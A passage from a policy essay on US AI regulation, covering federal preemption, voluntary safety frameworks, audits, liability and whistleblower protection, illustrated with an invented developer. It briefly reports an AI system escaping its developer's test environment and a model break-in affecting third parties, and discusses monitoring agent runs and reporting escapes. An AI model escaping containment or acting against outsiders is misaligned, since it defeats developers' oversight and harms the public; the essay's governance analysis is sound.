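Federal proposals now also leave more state law in place. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. The summer's accidents probably contributed more to this change than the companies' promises did. When the first version of the FRONTIER Act appeared in July, its co-sponsor Erin Houchin, in a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, cited that week's news that an AI system had broken out of its developer's test environment.

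### What the laws took from company practice

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks before the law required it. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul developers promised governments that they would publish such frameworks. California made publication compulsory for large frontier developers in September 2025. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes this approach as an emerging consensus.

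Government testing developed in a similar way. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give a federal institute access to new models before release. The June 2026 order extended the voluntary approach, and the MONITOR Act would make approval compulsory. These examples support the argument that private practice prepares for law, as it did when states adopted the boiler code.

However, legislators dropped some duties that companies had not already accepted. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and let the state sue over serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The state bills that followed put more weight on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The first compulsory audits of this kind are now due in Illinois in 2028, two years after California's would have started.

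Voluntary safeguards do not fully explain that delay. Newsom said he objected to the bill because it regulated models by size rather than by how people used them, and he feared it would give the public a false sense of security. Many companies and investors had also lobbied against it.

There is clearer evidence that a company tried to use voluntary commitments in place of law, though not that it succeeded. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both. Lawmakers did not include that general exemption in SB 53.

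AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 indicators, using information public by the end of 2024. On average they earned about half of the available marks, and they did especially badly on protecting model weights. The scores may understate what some companies did, because a company would have lost marks for precautions it took but didn't disclose. But a regulator that accepted the commitments as a substitute for law would have had the same difficulty checking whether companies kept them.

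Developers have also asked for laws. OpenAI contacted congressional offices on 9 September 2026 to urge members to pass "foundational AI safety legislation", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. It was also promoting industry-led standards at the time. The two positions are compatible if OpenAI wants a law based on standards it helped to write.

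### Making private control bind

Suppose Ferrin, the invented developer, has promised to monitor its agents. A legislator who wants the promise to protect outsiders can start with disclosure. California can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework. This is useful, but it gives Ferrin a reason to promise less or to word its promises vaguely. The law could instead require every developer to publish the percentage of agent runs it monitors, including runs with unreleased models, and to report escapes whether or not they hurt anyone.

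Liability would give Ferrin a financial reason to care about the figure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm, without a blanket exemption, would attach consequences to a developer's other duties. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, a description that fits the Hugging Face break-in well.

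A bill in Ohio would instead reward developers for submitting to a licensed verifier. A court would presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care, though the victim could try to prove otherwise. This could encourage audits, but also protect Ferrin from claims over something the verifier never examined. If the verifier examined only Ferrin's chatbot, the presumption should not apply to claims over an escaped research agent. It should also lapse if Ferrin withheld evidence.

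Somebody other than Ferrin should appoint the auditor. The White House accord and the Illinois law let companies hire their own auditors, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government do the testing. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five frontier developers. But it warns that the agency's capacity would limit how well a requirement to test models before release works. If the agency could examine ten models a year and developers planned to release thirty, it would have to delay most of them or let them through with little scrutiny.

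Employees need legal protection too, because they may know that a disclosure is false before any auditor does. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many AI dangers aren't illegal yet. California's act goes further by protecting employees who report a catastrophic danger, but it mainly covers those whose job is to manage such risks. An engineer on another team who noticed an escaped agent might not qualify. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had no channel for whistleblowers, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

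Laws that protect people who report a danger do not protect them if they refuse to take part in it. Under American trucking law, which offers a model, an employer may not punish a driver for refusing to operate a vehicle if the driver reasonably fears that its condition could seriously injure the driver or the public, and has tried and failed to get the employer to fix it. Including the public is important because most people who would be hurt by an unsafe AI test are not present. A similar law could protect an engineer who refused to start a test after Ferrin rejected the engineer's request to turn on its monitoring software.
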